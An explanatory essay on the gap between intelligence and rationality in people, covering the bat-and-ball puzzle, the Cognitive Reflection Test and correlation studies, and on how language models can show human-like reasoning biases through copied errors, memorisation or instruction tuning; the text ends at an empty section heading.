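# Why intelligent people reason badly, and which of the causes apply to AI

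## What separates intelligence from rationality

Psychologists distinguish intelligence from rationality. Intelligence is the set of mental abilities that intelligence tests measure, such as solving new problems and holding information in mind. Rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Highly intelligent people still make systematic errors of judgment, and psychologists have proposed several causes, ranging from too little effort to wishful thinking. Most of these proposals are older than language models, which are AI systems that respond to text with text. Language models also make errors of judgment, some of which resemble human errors.

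The psychologists Stanovich and West (2014) argue in *What intelligence tests miss* that the tests leave out parts of thinking. They note that critics usually complain about the absence of empathy, motivation or social skill, which does not challenge the tests as a measure of thinking. There is a fair case for treating intelligence as the whole of good thinking. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this overlap as a single general factor, *g*, and Stanovich and West concede that hardly any mental process is independent of it.

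Intelligence tests leave out rationality, which has two forms. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs in proportion to the available evidence. People fall short of it when they are overconfident in their own knowledge, or when they ignore how common a disease is when reading a test result. Instrumental rationality is taking the action that best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. People fall short of it when rewording the same two options reverses their choice, or when they keep trading long-term welfare for small immediate rewards. A person can have one form without the other, as when a gambler knows the exact odds but still bets the rent money.

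Many definitions of intelligence mention adaptive decision making, but Stanovich and West point out that the items on standard intelligence tests look nothing like measures of it. Test scores also correlate only modestly with rationality, so they are a weak indirect measure of it. One reason for the modest correlation is that people taking a test know that each item is a problem that needs work. In ordinary life, they have to notice for themselves that the first answer that comes to mind needs checking.

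### The bat-and-ball problem

Psychologists study such lapses with heuristics-and-biases tasks, problems designed so that a tempting first answer differs from the one that logic, probability or decision theory gives. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began this line of research in the 1970s. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) later popularized its best-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs exactly one dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

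Most people think of 10 cents. To see why that is wrong, let *x* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together cost 1.10:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x + 1.00 = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. That answer is the solution to a simpler equation, x + 1.00 = 1.10, which treats the dollar as the price of the bat instead of the difference between the two prices. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, used a version with 140 people in a park and 100 more adults than children. The correct equation is 100 + 2x = 140, which gives 20 children, but people seem to solve 100 + x = 140 and answer 40. In every problem of this form, the tempting answer is twice the correct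 one.

The bat-and-ball problem takes little computing power. The algebra is secondary-school material, and checking the intuitive answer is even easier, since subtracting 10 cents from a dollar leaves 90 cents, not the dollar the puzzle requires. That wrong answer comes to mind before a person has done any work. Frederick contrasted this with finding the square root of 19,163, where no number comes to mind and a person either knows a method and applies it or has no answer.

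Frederick added two more problems to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, which he presented as a measure of the ability or disposition to resist the first response that comes to mind. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is day 24, but because the patch doubles daily, it covered half the lake one day earlier, on day 47.

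He had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who get the problem right. Some of those who wrote 5 cents had crossed out 10 cents beside it, and nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. People also did much better on a problem with harder arithmetic, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (the bagel costs 12 cents).

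Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American students. Only 17 percent solved all three problems, and 33 percent solved none. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 48 percent solved all three, at Princeton 26 percent, and at the University of Toledo 5 percent. Scores rose with the selectivity of the university, so ability helps. But about half the MIT students missed at least one problem, even though a schoolchild can follow the solutions.

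### What the error reveals

The natural explanation is that people fail because they do not stop to check. Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich took this view in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, conjecturing that the test measures a tendency toward miserly processing that intelligence tests do not assess. Frederick had gone further in 2005, writing that catching the error is almost the same as solving the problem.

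He later had to qualify that. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants, most of them on this one puzzle. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the main figures. A printed warning that many people miss the problem raised the share of correct answers from 13 to 23 percent. A hint that 10 cents is not the answer added between 16 and 23 percentage points, but many people still failed. When asked to consider 5 cents as the answer, 31 percent of people got it right, and when simply told to enter 5 cents, 77 percent did. Some of the other 23 percent may not have read the question, since this was an online survey, but inattention can hardly explain all of these results.

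CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes another of their experiments, which bears more directly on how the error survives. The researchers told one group that a bat costs $100 and a ball $10. They had another group work out the prices from a version of the puzzle, and most of that group arrived at the same two numbers. They then asked everyone whether the prices differ by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three quarters of the second group tried to defend the claim. These people could subtract 10 from 100, but they did the check badly after producing the answer themselves.

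Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check their answers, but only approximately. With the standard prices, the mistaken answer leaves a gap of 90 cents where the problem requires a dollar, which is close enough to pass a careless check. If the bat cost only 60 cents more than the ball, subtraction would put the ball at 50 cents and the bat at 60. That gap is only 10 cents, so the mistake would be hard to overlook. In their data, as the price difference shrank, solution rates rose from 14 to 57 percent and people slowed down.

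Researchers also dispute whether the test measures reflection at all. Sinayev and Peters argued in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that its items also require numerical ability, so a low score might reflect poor arithmetic. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that mathematical reflection tests correlated with moral decisions in the same way as an ordinary mathematics test did, but logic-based reflection tests did not. Meyer and Frederick believe the puzzle tests more than mathematics, partly because some people find the right answer as soon as they learn that 10 cents is wrong. These people could do the arithmetic but had not done it. Those who stay wrong after the hint may lack the skill or be unwilling to start again, and the puzzle doesn't show which. Too little effort is therefore one cause of the error, but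 probably not the only one.

### Dysrationalia

Stanovich (1993) had named the gap between intelligence and rationality well before this, in *Dysrationalia*. The term, modeled on dyslexia, means the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence, and is not a clinical diagnosis. Educational psychologists at the time commonly defined a learning disability by comparing performance with intelligence, so a dyslexic child was one who read much worse than their intelligence would predict. Stanovich proposed that a person could similarly reason much worse than their intelligence would predict. He introduced the category partly to make his colleagues think harder about the role they gave intelligence in such definitions.

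One of Stanovich's illustrations was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society that admits people only for high scores on intelligence tests. Of those who answered, 44 percent believed in astrology and 56 percent in extraterrestrial visitors. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that nobody had conclusively disproved these beliefs, and that the term "dysrationalia" could be applied to anyone whose opinions Stanovich did not share. He also complained that Stanovich had not explained what causes dysrationalia or how to measure it.

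Stanovich replied to the first complaint that the word applies to how a person arrives at a belief and weighs the evidence for it, whatever the belief is. That answer is reasonable, but it is easier to apply to a puzzle with a provable solution than to astrology. He took longer to answer the complaint about theory. His fullest answer was his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, which he summarised the same year in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. He traced dysrationalia to a processing problem, in which people default to mental operations that take little effort, and a content problem, in which they lack knowledge that rational thought requires. Psychologists already had tasks that can measure both.

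Adding work from other psychologists gives a longer list of proposed causes:

- People use the least effortful mental process available even when a better one is within reach, a tendency called cognitive miserliness.
- People differ in their thinking dispositions, their usual ways of using their abilities, and some rarely look for evidence against their own view.
- A person may never have learned the rule that a problem requires, which Stanovich calls a mindware gap, after David Perkins's word "mindware" for learned rules, knowledge and strategies of reasoning.
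- A person may have acquired beliefs or rules that themselves cause irrational thought, such as a conspiracy theory, and these are contaminated mindware.
- A simple rule of judgment may suit the environment in which it developed and fail in a different one.
- A wish for a certain conclusion may steer the reasoning toward it, which is motivated reasoning.

### How a language model is made

Whether any of these causes could operate in a language model depends on how developers build it. A model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the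 function again.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and have the model predict each token from those before it. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The error is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts and much of the pattern of written argument. Because the error depends on how well the model predicts what people actually wrote, the model lowers its error by predicting a falsehood wherever people wrote one.

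A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then usually collect judgments, from people or another model, about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. This second step favors answers that the judges approve of, whether or not they are accurate.

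Many recent models are also trained to reason. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and on problems with a known solution, such as those in mathematics or programming, a program checks the result. Training then makes the sequences of steps that led to correct answers more probable. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the tokens it writes before answering are called reasoning tokens. Each token requires another run of the function, so the number of reasoning tokens is a rough measure of the computation, or effort, that the model puts into a problem.

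Each human cause in the list depends on some condition, and it applies to AI only if a trained system meets that condition. Miserliness requires that thinking takes time or effort and that a less demanding process is available. A mindware gap requires that nobody taught the rule, which is unlikely for a system trained on a great many textbooks. Contaminated mindware requires only a learner who picks up beliefs from others, and motivated reasoning requires something that favours one conclusion over another. Errors alone can't show which of these conditions a system meets. The bat-and-ball problem has been in print for more than twenty years, often with the wrong answer discussed beside it, so a model that answers "10 cents" may have skipped a check it could have made or may be repeating the number that often follows the question.

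## How large the gap is in people

Published correlations between intelligence and rationality range from near 0 to about .70. A correlation of 1 would mean that intelligence predicts rationality perfectly, leaving no gap to explain, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help to predict rationality at all. Much of the variation comes from which rationality tasks the studies use.

### A study of 331 people

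Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had some college education. Each person took ten tests of mental ability and four sets of heuristics-and-biases problems:

- In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A has an even number on its other side, and people must pick the two cards that would test it. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is behind it.
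- In conjunction problems, people read a description of Linda, a former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be the more likely one.
- In stereotype problems, people learn that a group contains 5 engineers and 995 lawyers. They then read about Jack, a randomly chosen member who likes science fiction and writes computer programs, and say which profession he is more likely to have. The scoring counts "lawyer" as correct.
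- In diagnostic problems, people estimate a probability from a test result. One driver in 1,000 is drunk, and a breathalyzer catches every drunk driver but also flags 5 percent of sober ones. Among 1,000 drivers it would flag the 1 who is drunk and about 50 who are sober, so a driver who fails the test has only a 2 percent chance of being drunk.

People did worse than they would have by guessing. They solved an average of 0.74 out of 10 card problems, where guessing would solve one in six, or 1.7. They solved 2.3 out of 7 conjunction problems, where guessing would solve 3.5, and 37 percent of the stereotype problems, where guessing would solve 50 percent. Scores this low are expected on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

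Oddly, people who did well on everything else gave answers further from the correct probability on the diagnostic problems. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect the wording, since some items left out how often the test gives a false alarm, which is needed to work out the answer. They dropped these problems from the main analysis because a combined score would have been hard to interpret. That is understandable, but it makes the remaining tasks look more alike than the original four were.

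A score on any one task reflects a general skill, features peculiar to that task, and luck. The researchers then used statistical methods to estimate what the remaining three tasks had in common, which psychologists call a latent variable. This shared part accounted for 74 percent of the variation in conjunction scores, 33 percent in stereotype scores and only 11 percent in card scores, so "rationality" in this study mostly means skill with probabilities.

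Latent rationality correlated .54 with latent general intelligence, which the researchers estimated from all ten ability tests. A model that treated the two as the same trait fit the data significantly worse.

### What a correlation of .54 means

The square of a correlation gives the share of variance, a measure of how much people differ, that two traits have in common. The square of .54 is .29, so intelligence accounts for about 29 percent of the differences in rationality, and other sources account for the remaining 71 percent.

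The same number can say how often an intelligent person will be less rational than average. Suppose that both traits are normally distributed, following the familiar bell curve, and take people exactly one standard deviation above average in intelligence. They have an IQ of 115, which is higher than about 84 percent of the population. Measured in standard deviations from the average, their rationality works out as follows:

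average rationality = .54 × 1 = .54

spread around that average = √(1 − .54²) = .84

share below the population average = Φ(−.54 / .84) = Φ(−.64) ≈ .26

Assuming a normal distribution, about 26 percent of people with an IQ of 115 would be less rational than the average person, as would about 10 percent of people with an IQ of 130. Intelligence is an advantage, but highly intelligent people with below-average rationality are not rare.

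These correlations measure how people compare with one another, not how well they reason. If everyone failed most of the problems and the most intelligent failed slightly fewer, the correlation could still be very high. The low scores in Atlanta and the errors that half of Frederick's MIT students made on his three puzzles are evidence about how well people reason.

Burgoyne and colleagues also looked at three narrower abilities. Rationality correlated .56 with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems), .44 with working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), and .49 with attention control. In one test of attention control, a signal flashes on one side of a screen, and people must look to the other side to catch a letter before it disappears. They must suppress an automatic response, much as they must in the bat-and-ball problem.

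Once the researchers took attention control into account, the correlation between working memory and rationality fell from .44 to .10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation between fluid intelligence and rationality fell from .56 to .32. Attention control may therefore matter because it helps people hold back the first answer that comes to mind. But attention control and fluid intelligence correlated at .93 until the researchers removed one of the attention tests, so it is uncertain how much each contributes to rationality.

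### Correlations for different skills

Stanovich, West and Toplak published a much broader test of rationality, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Its 20 subtests cover skills such as probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning and resistance to misleading wording, and it also measures four thinking dispositions. In a review of the book, Makay (2019) notes that the full test may take several hours and that its developers regard it as a prototype. He adds that it omits some important biases, including myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favor of what one already believes.

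Stanovich gave the correlations between intelligence and the CART's components in the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*. They are about .45 to .55 for probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, and judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe. They are about .25 to .35 for avoiding framing effects (where the wording of the options changes the choice), anchoring (where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it), and overconfidence. They are fairly low for temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait.

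Ritchie (2017), also reviewing the book, drew attention to a much higher number. Total scores on the CART correlated .695 with a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. "So much for 'what intelligence tests miss'", he wrote, and he expected a fuller intelligence test to produce an even higher correlation. A correlation of .695 means that the two tests share 48 percent of their variance. (The review also says "over two thirds", which looks like a confusion of the correlation with its square.)

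This seriously challenges the idea that the CART measures something very different from intelligence. But part of the overlap may exist because some subtests measure knowledge, and intelligent people tend to acquire more of it. One subtest covers financial literacy. In a meta-analysis of 64 samples with 62,194 people, Callis and colleagues (2023) estimated that financial literacy correlates .62 with general intelligence.

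The table gives the same calculation for an IQ of 115 at each correlation, again assuming normal distributions. The bottom row is for a correlation of zero, for comparison.

| Measure of rationality | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variance | People with an IQ of 115 who score below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CART | .695 | 48% | 17% |
| Latent rationality in Burgoyne and colleagues | .54 | 29% | 26% |
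| Probabilistic and scientific reasoning | .45 to .55 | 20 to 30% | 26 to 31% |
| Framing, anchoring and overconfidence | .25 to .35 | 6 to 12% | 35 to 40% |
| No relationship | 0 | 0% | 50% |

### Are the low correlations real?

Critics have argued that the lower correlations are partly products of poor measurement. A test is reliable if it ranks people in much the same way each time, and an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. The relation is roughly:

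observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

In the Atlanta study, the rationality tasks were less reliable (.44 to .69) than the ability tests (.72 to .91). The stereotype problems (reliability .46) correlated .33 with a standard test of fluid intelligence (reliability .81). Correcting for unreliability, by dividing .33 by √(.46 × .81), gives about .54, so unreliability could hide a large part of the relationship. Latent variables correct for this, which is a good reason to trust the study's main figure over the raw correlations between single tasks, none of which exceeded .40.

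Some of the problems also have debatable answers. In one stereotype problem, 3 people live in a condo and 997 in a farmhouse, and Kurt works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. The answer scored as correct is that he probably lives in a farmhouse. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit a condo resident as a farmhouse resident, it almost cancels the odds of 332 to 1 against a condo. A clever person who weighs the description carefully could therefore lose a point. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

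A second objection is that much of the research used university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. If the true correlation is .54 and a sample has only half the usual spread in intelligence, the standard formula predicts a correlation of about .31. One of Stanovich's strongest claims relies on student samples. Stanovich and West report that framing, anchoring and several other classic effects are nearly independent of intelligence in university samples when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Such designs are closer to ordinary life, where nobody shows people the same choice in two wordings. But results from students don't establish that these effects are nearly independent of intelligence in the general population. The Atlanta sample was broader and still produced a correlation well below 1,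 so a narrow range can't account for the whole gap.

Unreliable measurement doesn't fully explain the weak correlations either. *Overemphasized "g"* (Stankov, 2017) summarizes a study by Stankov, Predrag Teovanović and Goran Knežević that measured seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and the sunk cost effect (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it). The measures were reliable enough, yet their average correlation with one another was only .06. It took at least two factors to describe them, and those factors correlated only .17 on average with intelligence. Stankov accepts that this fits Stanovich's claim that the biases lie largely outside intelligence, but he doubts that they form a broad trait of rationality or belong with the abilities that intelligence tests measure.

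### Does something else explain rationality?

Other critics accept that rationality tasks have something in common but argue that it is an ability already known by another name. *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2022) reports two studies that found a single factor behind several bias tasks, though it accounted for only a modest part of the variation. The factor correlated more strongly with numeracy (skill with numbers) and actively open-minded thinking (a disposition to consider evidence against one's own view) than with fluid intelligence, personality or the other measures tested.

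*Numeracy vs. Intelligence* reports a similar result for decision-making skill, based on a five-hour set of tests with 300 participants. In its model, intelligent people make better decisions largely because they are more numerate, meaning better with practical probabilities.

How much this result weakens Stanovich's case depends on what numeracy is. If numeracy is part of intelligence, then intelligence explains much of what rationality tasks share. If it is a set of learned rules, the result fits his own account of mindware gaps. Numeracy is probably some of both, since people must learn how probabilities work and more intelligent people learn this more easily. The role of open-minded thinking is harder to attribute to intelligence, because it concerns how people use their abilities.

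The boldest claim linking intelligence to rationality comes from a twin study of 1,570 people by Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate the influence of genes by comparing how alike the two kinds of twins are. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a single general ability accounted for scores on both intelligence and rationality tests, and that adding a separate rationality factor did not improve the model. Bates concluded that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available."

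However, Bates measured rationality only with the Cognitive Reflection Test. His result is good evidence that performance on the bat-and-ball problem and similar questions overlaps heavily with intelligence, but it can't show the same for anchoring or temporal discounting.

### One trait or a collection of skills

Stanovich's main reply is that his critics are looking for a trait he doesn't believe exists. He and his critics think about measurement in two different ways. In a reflective model, one underlying trait causes all the scores. Researchers usually treat fluid intelligence this way. A person who has more of it should do better on many kinds of puzzles, so scores on those puzzles should rise together. If they don't, something is wrong with the tests or with the idea of the trait.

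In a formative model, the scores make up the trait. Beautiful Minds quotes Stanovich's example of life stress, which researchers have defined by events such as losing a job, getting divorced and falling ill. Each event adds to a person's stress, so an index of them can be useful even if the events are unrelated. Stanovich thinks rationality is similar because its components require different knowledge and involve different ways of avoiding effort. He therefore sees no reason to expect a general factor of rationality. He and his colleagues once published a composite score, which he now counts among his greatest regrets because it suggested a single trait similar to *g*. He also concedes that he warned against this interpretation much too late and that some of his group's earlier writing may have misled people.

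The formative view explains why studies disagree so much. If rationality is a collection of skills, its correlation with intelligence depends on which skills are included. Adding probability problems to a test will raise the correlation, and adding temporal discounting problems will lower it. So the correlations of .695 for the CART and .17 for Stankov's biases can both be correct.

But if there is no single trait of rationality, as this reply holds, Stanovich cannot use a single number to show that rationality is separate from intelligence, and has to make the case one skill at a time. There is also some evidence that these skills share a common element. When Burgoyne and colleagues removed the influence of general intelligence, their three remaining tasks still had something in common. Grimm and Richter (2024) likewise found a general factor, alongside more specific ones, in four tests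 of reasoning given to 299 people.

The common element could be a disposition to override first answers, knowledge of probability and logic, or practice with trick questions. Both studies used reasoning problems with definite answers. Very little of the common element remains in the wider mix of biases that Stankov describes, which includes judgments about sunk costs. Stanovich's view therefore seems right for rationality as a whole, though a narrower skill at solving logical and probabilistic problems may well exist.

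### How much is left to explain

Intelligence accounts for roughly 30 percent of the differences between people in probabilistic reasoning, the best-studied part of rationality, after correction for measurement error. It accounts for nearly half of the differences in overall CART scores and about a tenth of those in framing and anchoring. Some of the remaining differences have causes other than irrationality. In uncorrected scores, some are due to chance, and some come from questions like the one about Kurt. Differences in temporal discounting can also reflect circumstances, since a person who is short of money has a good reason to want it now.

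Some of the remainder matters outside the laboratory. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who did worse on a set of decision problems had more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Faulty test questions alone are unlikely to explain that pattern.

The correlations with intelligence range from about .50 for probabilistic reasoning to almost zero for myside bias. This variation suggests that a lack of mental capacity does not explain all these errors. If it did, the correlations should be about equal after allowing for unreliable tests. Skills that depend on rules taught in school should correlate with intelligence because intelligent people learn such rules more readily. Avoiding an anchor takes little capacity, but a person has to notice the anchor.

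A single cause other than capacity, such as cognitive miserliness, would not fit the evidence well either. People prone to one bias would also be prone to the others, which is unlikely because correlations between reliable measures of different biases average .06. Several causes would produce the observed pattern if each affected some errors more than others and depended on intelligence to a different degree.

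## How a model can show a human error without its human cause

A language model and a person can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The error has a shared cause if the same condition, such as too little thought, produces it in both. It is a copied error if the model reproduces a mistake from its training text without the condition that led people to make it.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces models' biases to human errors in the pretraining text, to post-training on the judgments of biased people, and to the design of the models themselves. The design can produce errors that look human even without the other two causes. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which can make the order of the options affect the answer, whatever the training text contained.

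### A test for shared causes

The following questions help to tell these origins apart for any proposed cause:

1. What condition produces the error in people?
2. Does that condition hold for the model?
3. Does the model make the error that the condition predicts, and in the same direction as people?
4. Does the error change when researchers change the condition?

People who never learned to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease have a mindware gap, and they overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. A model trained on many statistics textbooks has probably learned the rule. If it makes the same mistake even after a researcher states the rule in the prompt, a mindware gap is unlikely to be the cause.

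The direction of an error matters because the same irrelevant details can sway models and people in opposite directions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, on six biases. Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing reliably moved the models' answers in the opposite direction from that expected in people. The models were still sensitive to wording that should have made no difference, but simply copying human answers would not produce a reversed effect.

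The correlations that reveal the gap in people have no direct equivalent for a single model. They come from comparing many individuals, whereas one model's gap consists of high ability on some tasks and poor judgment on others. Researchers could correlate scores across many models, but models often share training data and methods, so they are not independent in the way that people in a sample are. However, researchers can do things to a model that they can't do to a person, such as retraining it from the same starting point with different examples.

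### Diagnosing the answer "10 cents"

Suppose a model answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. The error has two parts, a tempting answer and a failure to correct it. A researcher can test whether the tempting answer came from memorised text by changing the problem, for example to a notebook and a pen that cost $3.30 together, where the notebook costs $3.00 more than the pen. The pen costs 15 cents, but the tempting answer is 30 cents. A model that solves this version but answers "10 cents" to the original has probably copied the error from memorised text.

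The researcher can also let the model write more reasoning tokens before it answers. If the error disappears, the model had probably used too little computation. If the error remains after both changes, the model may lack a rule, such as how to turn "costs more than" into an equation. Both changes may also correct the error in the same model, because the model can learn the tempting answer from its training text and fail to check it in a short response.

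Each step of this diagnosis can mislead. New numbers also change how well people do, even though they have not memorised the answer. In Meyer and Frederick's data, more people solved the problem when the price difference was smaller. The notebook problem avoids this by multiplying every price by three, so the wrong answer comes as close to passing a careless check as it did before.

A tester can also change the problem so that the famous solution becomes wrong. If the bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00, the ball does cost 10 cents, and a model that answers "5 cents" is probably repeating the published solution. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar failure. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the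 surgeon is the boy's mother. In examples from 2024, models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died instead.

Such failures don't prove that a model can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues compare them to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two". They know the Ark was Noah's but match the question to a familiar one. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how different a new problem must be to rule out memorisation. Changing the names and prices may not be enough if the training text contains hundreds of similar puzzles.

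An error that survives rewording can still come from the training text. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for arbitrary choices, then reworded each request to fit 30 everyday settings. An instruction-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B, a model from 2025, always answered "Monarch" when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still did in 93 percent of the reworded requests. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of the original requests but 13 percent of the reworded ones.

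The persistent answers were more likely to come from pretraining. Of the most persistent answers, 62 percent matched the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21 percent of the least persistent. Post-training mostly added answers that depended on the wording, which rose from 8 percent of the questions in the pretrained model to 39 percent in the final model. Persistent answers rose only from 10 to 13 percent.

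None of these choices is a reasoning error, since any butterfly would do. But the study shows why rewording can't identify every copied error. A model can memorise the answer to one puzzle or learn a general tendency from many examples of people making the same kind of mistake. Rewording the puzzle would remove the memorised answer but might not affect the tendency.

The effect of more reasoning is hard to test because raising a model's token limit does not always make it reason much more. In Kraishan's experiment, raising the limit for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens raised its average use only from 437 to 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens the models actually used, and found that bias did not reliably decline as use rose in any of the four reasoning models. An instruction to restate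 every number before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring problems, although the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). The content of a model's output may therefore matter more than its length.

When longer reasoning does help, the extra computation may not be the reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines the prompt "Let's think step by step". The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training, as an initial demonstration that an instruction's effect depends partly on the text that accompanied it in the training data. The usual prompt may work partly because it leads the model to write in the style of a worked solution, and worked solutions are correct more often than quick replies.

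Finally, an error that remains after both changes may come from the way a model receives its input. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception, since the model could fail the task even if it can count.

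### Instruction tuning and belief bias

Changing the question can only suggest where an error came from, so some researchers have compared models at different stages of training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had been through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Some versions had also been trained on human preferences.

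One of the biases they studied was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Consider this argument:

All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. Therefore, some diamonds are transparent.

The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the transparent gems might all be emeralds. People see the flaw more easily when the argument uses invented words, as in "All zint are thade". Jonathan Evans and colleagues demonstrated belief bias in people in 1983, and Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported it in a pretrained language model in 2022. Belief bias is one kind of content effect, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how well a person or a model handles its logic.

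Itzhak and colleagues also tested the certainty effect. Given a choice between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, many people take the certain money. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 20 percent chance of $4,000 or a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and many people now prefer the larger prize. A person who maximises expected utility would choose the same prize both times:

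0.80 × u(4,000) compared with 1.00 × u(3,000)

0.20 × u(4,000) compared with 0.25 × u(3,000)

Here *u* is the value the person places on a sum of money, with *u*(0) set to zero. The second line is the first divided by four, so the same side is larger in both.

For each bias, the researchers measured how often a model chose a target answer with and without the feature that triggers the bias. The score is the difference between the two proportions, so 0 means no effect and 1 is the largest possible effect in the human direction. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the score is how much accuracy rises when a conclusion's believability favors that answer. The table gives scores for three pretrained models and their tuned versions.

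| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (2020), pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-003 (2022), tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (2020), pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (2022), tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (2023), pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (2023), tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

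A score near zero can mean that a model is not really doing the task, so these large increases don't necessarily show that tuning taught the models to be biased. On another set of problems, GPT-3 davinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Among the GPT models from before GPT-4, those that were better at judging arguments also showed more belief bias, as we would expect if a model needs some ability before an argument's content can mislead it.

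The pretrained Mistral 7B provides more direct evidence. After the researchers put a few unrelated example questions in the prompt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other pretrained models did not change in this way, but this one case shows that a pretrained model can have a tendency that the standard test misses. The researchers left open whether the biases came from pretraining, tuning or both.

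### The cross-tuning experiment

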